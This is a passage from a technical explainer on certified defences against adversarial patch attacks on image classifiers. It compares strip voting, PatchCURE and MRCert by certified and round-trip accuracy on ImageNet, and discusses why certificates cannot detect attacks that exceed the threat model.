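Published certified accuracy is computed from clean test pictures with known labels, but a deployed system may receive pictures that already contain a sticker. Xiang and colleagues nevertheless treat PatchCURE's percentage as an estimate of the deployed system's robustness.

The verifier can still certify the picture it receives without seeing the clean one. Suppose an attacker changed one 5 by 5 region of the clean picture. Changing that region back would restore the clean picture, so it is one of the pictures that a one-patch change to the received picture can produce. If the certificate proves that no such change alters the defence's output, the output is the same as it would have been on the clean picture.

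The same reasoning works for norm limits, because the distance between two images is the same in both directions. It fails for attacks that work in only one direction, such as adding tokens to a prompt, which erase-and-check protects against. Getting from the received prompt back to the original means removing tokens, so a proof about further additions to the received prompt would not cover the original.

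A certificate of this kind guarantees that the defence's label is the same one it would have given to the clean picture, but that label may be wrong. A defence with low clean accuracy will therefore attach valid certificates to wrong labels more often.

Voting can provide these certificates if the clean picture has about twice the usual lead. A sticker that reaches Δ votes can reduce the lead by 2Δ, and the received picture must still lead by more than 2Δ to be certified. The clean lead must therefore exceed 4Δ to guarantee a certificate after any attack. With strips four pixels wide, a three-pixel sticker reaches six of the 32 votes. If the clean vote is 29 to 3 for "stop", the worst attack leaves 23 to 9, a lead of 14, which exceeds the required 12. A five-pixel sticker reaches eight votes, so the clean lead would have to exceed 32, which is impossible with 32 votes. If "stop" wins ties,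 a unanimous clean vote is enough.

### Why two masks are not enough

Double-masking cannot certify a successful attack in this way. Since the true label is unknown, the verifier must check that every copy with two masks gets the same label as the unmasked received picture. Suppose the clean stop sign meets this condition, and a sticker then makes the base network label the unmasked picture "speed limit". One mask covers the sticker completely. The copy with that mask is identical to the clean picture with the same mask, so its label is still "stop". That differs from the label of the unmasked picture, so the certificate fails.

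Zhou and colleagues, who proved this result, designed MRCert (October 2026) to avoid the problem. It first checks whether every copy with two masks gets the same label as the unmasked picture. If so, it outputs that label. Otherwise, it looks for a first mask after which no two further masks change the label. Such a mask has probably covered a sticker, so MRCert outputs the label found under it. A later stage tries to recover the label when there seem to be two stickers, but gives no certificate.

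MRCert certifies an attacked picture only if the label under the first mask stays the same when any three further masks are added. The certificate covers every one-patch change to the received picture, so the proof has to allow for two stickers, the real one and an imagined one. The first mask covers the real sticker, the second can cover the imagined one, and the other two check that the label is stable.

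Zhou and colleagues tested this on the 500 patched ImageNet pictures. For each picture, the attack took 150 steps from each of 80 random starting points. It had full access to the base network but did not account for MRCert's recovery step. With 16-pixel patches, the base network misclassified 427 of the pictures, probably including some it would have got wrong without a patch. MRCert returned the correct label with a certificate for 35.1% of those 427. PatchCURE certified none of them, as the proof implies, but it was more accurate on all 500 patched pictures, at 67.6% compared with MRCert's 62.4%.

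An attack aimed at the recovery step might reduce the 35.1%. The round-trip accuracy in the table is more reliable. It is the share of clean pictures for which MRCert can prove in advance that the picture will get a correct label and a certificate after any one-patch attack. All figures are percentages of the ImageNet validation set.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Certified, 16 pixels | Round-trip, 16 pixels | Certified, 32 pixels | Round-trip, 32 pixels |
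|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strip voting | 71.4 | 50.9 | 30.5 | 41.2 | 12.1 |
| PatchCURE | 81.4 to 81.6 | 63.5 | impossible | 53.4 | impossible |
| MRCert | 81.3 | 57.8 | 38.7 | 39.5 | 15.6 |

The guaranteed 38.7% is higher than the observed 35.1% because the 35.1% excludes the 73 patched pictures that the base network still classified correctly, and MRCert certified almost all of those. It certified 44.2% of all 500 patched pictures. With 32-pixel patches, it certified 24.8% of the attacked pictures but guarantees only 15.6% against every attack.

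MRCert beats voting on round-trip accuracy at both patch sizes and keeps about ten points more clean accuracy. But it certifies fewer clean pictures than PatchCURE because it requires agreement under three masks instead of two. Certifying the validation set took 34 hours on one graphics card, or about 2.4 seconds per picture, which a deployed system would add to each prediction if it certified every picture.

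### When the attacker exceeds the limit

A certificate for a received picture cannot show that the attacker stayed within the threat model. If someone replaces the whole stop sign with a photograph of a speed-limit sign, strip voting may certify "speed limit" by 32 votes to none. The certificate is still correct, because it guarantees only that a small sticker could not change this result.

Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking Certified Defenses*, altered images with smooth shifts in colour and shading that people hardly notice but that exceed the certified l2 or l-infinity limits. Networks defended by randomized smoothing or certified training then gave wrong labels, often with certificates as strong as those for natural images.

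Such a change can have a very large norm. An ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. Making each one ten steps darker moves the picture by an l2 distance of about 15, more than 20 times the radius of 0.64 in the earlier smoothing example.

The standard reply is that these attacks lie outside the threat model, which is correct as a defence of the theorems. If the clean picture has a certified radius R and the altered one has a different label with a certified radius R′, the two must be at least R + R′ apart, because otherwise some picture would lie within both radii and have two labels. Ghiasi and colleagues' attack therefore breaks no certificate.

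A strong certificate does not show that a picture is genuine. A certificate for the received picture guarantees the clean label only if the attacker moved the picture by less than R′, and nobody can measure that distance without the clean picture. MRCert has the same limitation. If the received picture contains two stickers, the clean picture differs from it by more than one patch, so the certificate no longer guarantees the clean label.
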